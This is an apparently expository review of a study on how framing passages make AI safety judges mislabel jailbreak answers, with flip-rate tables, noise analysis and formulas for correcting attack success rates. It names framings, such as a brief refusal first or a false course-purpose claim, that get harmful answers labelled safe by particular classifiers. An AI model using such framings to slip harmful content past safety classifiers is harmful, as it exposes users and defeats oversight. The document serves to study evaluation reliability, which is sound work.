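*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether an answer's style changes its label. It adds short fixed passages before or after 600 existing answers from the JailbreakBench benchmark, half of them harmful and half refusals. The answers themselves are unchanged, so any change in label must come from the added passages.

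Six framings made harmful answers sound safe. They included a disclaimer, a show of ethical reflection, a brief refusal before the harmful text, and a false claim that the material was for a university course. Three others made refusals sound dangerous. The eight judges included two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. GPT-4o mini counted as two of the judges because it was used with two grading prompts.

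For each judge, the researchers took the answers it had labelled correctly without the framing and measured the share whose labels changed when they added the framing, which they call the flip rate. The table covers the framings for harmful answers and five of the judges.

| Flip rate | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini, stricter prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
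| Brief refusal first | 19.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| University course | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Ethical reflection | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Disclaimer | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Imitation reasoning | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Moralising ending | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most judges' verdicts barely changed under most framings. GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard 4 were also vulnerable to different framings. The university course framing hardly affected GPT-4o mini but caused Llama Guard 4's highest flip rate. Two papers that use different judges can therefore contain different errors even if they evaluate the same answers.

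The stricter grading prompt instructed GPT-4o mini to ignore tone and framing and to grade only whether the answer contained specific, usable harmful content. The ordinary prompt already included a warning that an answer can begin with a refusal and still be unsafe, but that warning was not enough. Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, which makes this the study's most useful result for other researchers.

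A simple rule-based judge, which looks for standard refusal phrases, did worst. Adding one short, compliant-sounding framing made it label as unsafe all 287 refusals it had correctly identified. This kind of judge is poorly suited to research on style because a model told to write like Shakespeare may refuse with "Nay, I shall not aid thee in this". The judge would find no standard phrase and count the refusal as a successful attack.

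### Noise and direction

A judge can change its label when it sees the same answer again, even without any framing. Zhou and colleagues measured this by having most of the judges label the original answers three times. The noise floor, which is the share of answers that did not get the same label all three times, was 0.5% for GPT-4o mini and 4.8% for DeepSeek Chat. DeepSeek's highest flip rate was 3.5%, so its flips can't be distinguished from noise. The highest rate for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was 1.2%, also below its floor of 1.5%.

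This standard is slightly demanding. If a judge gives an answer its less common label with probability *q*, two labels differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), but three labels are not all the same with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*). The floor is therefore 1.5 times the expected disagreement between one original label and one framed label. For DeepSeek, that expected disagreement would be 3.2%, still close to its highest flip rate.

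Noise should also move labels in both directions about equally, so the researchers checked the direction with McNemar's test, a paired test that ignores answers whose labels stayed the same. With the brief refusal, GPT-4o mini changed 58 labels from unsafe to safe and 2 from safe to unsafe. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would be rarer than one in a hundred trillion. With ethical reflection, the split was 14 to 5, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers tested nine framings on each judge, and after they corrected for the number of tests, the ethical reflection result was far from statistically significant.

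Ethical reflection still changed more labels than asking again did. Both framings made GPT-4o mini less consistent. Over three tries, 10.0% of the answers with the brief refusal and 3.3% of those with ethical reflection got mixed labels, compared with 0.5% of the original answers. But this noise accounts for little of the flip rates. Taking the majority of three labels lowered the rate only from 19.9% to 18.2% for the brief refusal and from 4.8% to 4.5% for ethical reflection. Llama Guard 4 was much more consistent. Almost all of its flips recurred on every try, so running it again would not help.

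Two people checked 100 of the flips and confirmed 90 as judge errors. In the other 10, the benchmark had labeled the answer a refusal although it contained usable harmful content. One checker was an author, and the other saw only 40 of the 145 items in the full check.

### Framing compared with writing in a style

The study doesn't measure how judges handle writing in a marked style. Its framed answers only add a few sentences to the original, while an answer in verse changes almost every word and may require a judge to interpret metaphors. The flip rates could be much higher for verse, or lower if judges rely mostly on an answer's opening.

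The brief refusal and the university course also change more than the tone, since they add claims about the answer or its purpose. The framings that changed only the tone give the closest estimate of the effect of style, which is small. They flipped 2.1% of correct labels on GPT-4o mini, 1.7% on Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% on any other language-model judge.

The brief refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o mini's labels for disinformation but none of the 17 for malware and hacking. The course framing had a similar pattern on Llama Guard 4. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges are less reliable on prose, where a framing sentence blends in, than on text that looks like code. Judges could therefore mislabel answers in a literary style more often, since most of these are prose or verse, but 17 malware and hacking answers are too few to be sure.

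A direct test would use pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in the style. The pairs would include both harmful answers and refusals, and people would have to check that the meaning didn't change within each pair. The noise floor and the paired test would stay the same.

If Llama Guard 4 labels a harmful answer safe while protecting a product, the answer reaches the user. The same mistake lowers an attack's published ASR when the classifier is used as the judge. If one classifier does both jobs, a style that fools it would let more harmful answers reach users while making the attack look less effective in the experiment.

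### How judge errors change an attack success rate

Judges make mistakes in both directions, and the effect on an ASR depends on how high the true rate is. Let *a* be the true ASR, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. Then:

measured ASR = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

The expert's check in Luo and colleagues' fan-fiction study gives realistic values. It implies that the judge caught about 85% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless ones, although the 5% is very rough because it rests on a single answer. With *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.05, the formula gives:

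| True ASR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|
| 4% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 85% | 73% |

This judge overstates rates below 25% and understates rates above it. If a style raises the true ASR from 4% to 40%, the measured rise is about 29 points instead of 36, and the measured ratio is 4.5 instead of 10. A judge with the same error rates on plain and styled requests thus makes a style look weaker than it is.

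A researcher who knows *s* and *f* can reverse the calculation:

*a* = (measured ASR − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For a measured rate of 37%, this gives 0.32 / 0.80 = 40%. For a measured rate of 5%, it gives zero, so when only a few answers to plain requests are judged harmful, all of them may be judge errors. This is another reason to distrust large ratios between styled and plain rates.

The correction fails if the style changes the judge's error rates. Suppose the true ASR is 40% for requests in some style, and the style makes the judge miss a fifth of the harmful answers it would otherwise catch, about as many as the brief refusal did on GPT-4o mini. Then *s* falls to 0.68 and the measured ASR to 30%. If the style instead leads the model to give vague answers that the judge wrongly flags a quarter of the time, *f* rises to 0.25 and the measured ASR to 49%. With both errors, the measured ASR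 is 42%, close to the true 40% only because the errors nearly cancel.

Icaro Lab's judges were instructed to mark doubtful answers unsafe, which probably raises *f* for interpretive essays, while GPT-4o mini's flips lower *s*. To correct for either effect, researchers need human labels for a sample of answers in each style and of answers to the plain requests. Panda and Rai, for example, have human labels only for the original wording.

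Judge errors can also make attacks seem to transfer when they don't. Suppose models A and B each give harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests, and only 4 requests work on both. The success rate on B is then 20% whether or not the request worked on A, so there is no transfer. Suppose also that 10 other requests draw harmless but technical-sounding essays from both models, and the judge calls them all harmful. It will record 30 successes on each model, 14 of them shared. The measured success rate on B becomes 47% for requests that seemed to work on A and 23% for the rest. Using two judges wouldn't help if both made the same mistake, but a person reading a sample of the shared successes could catch it.
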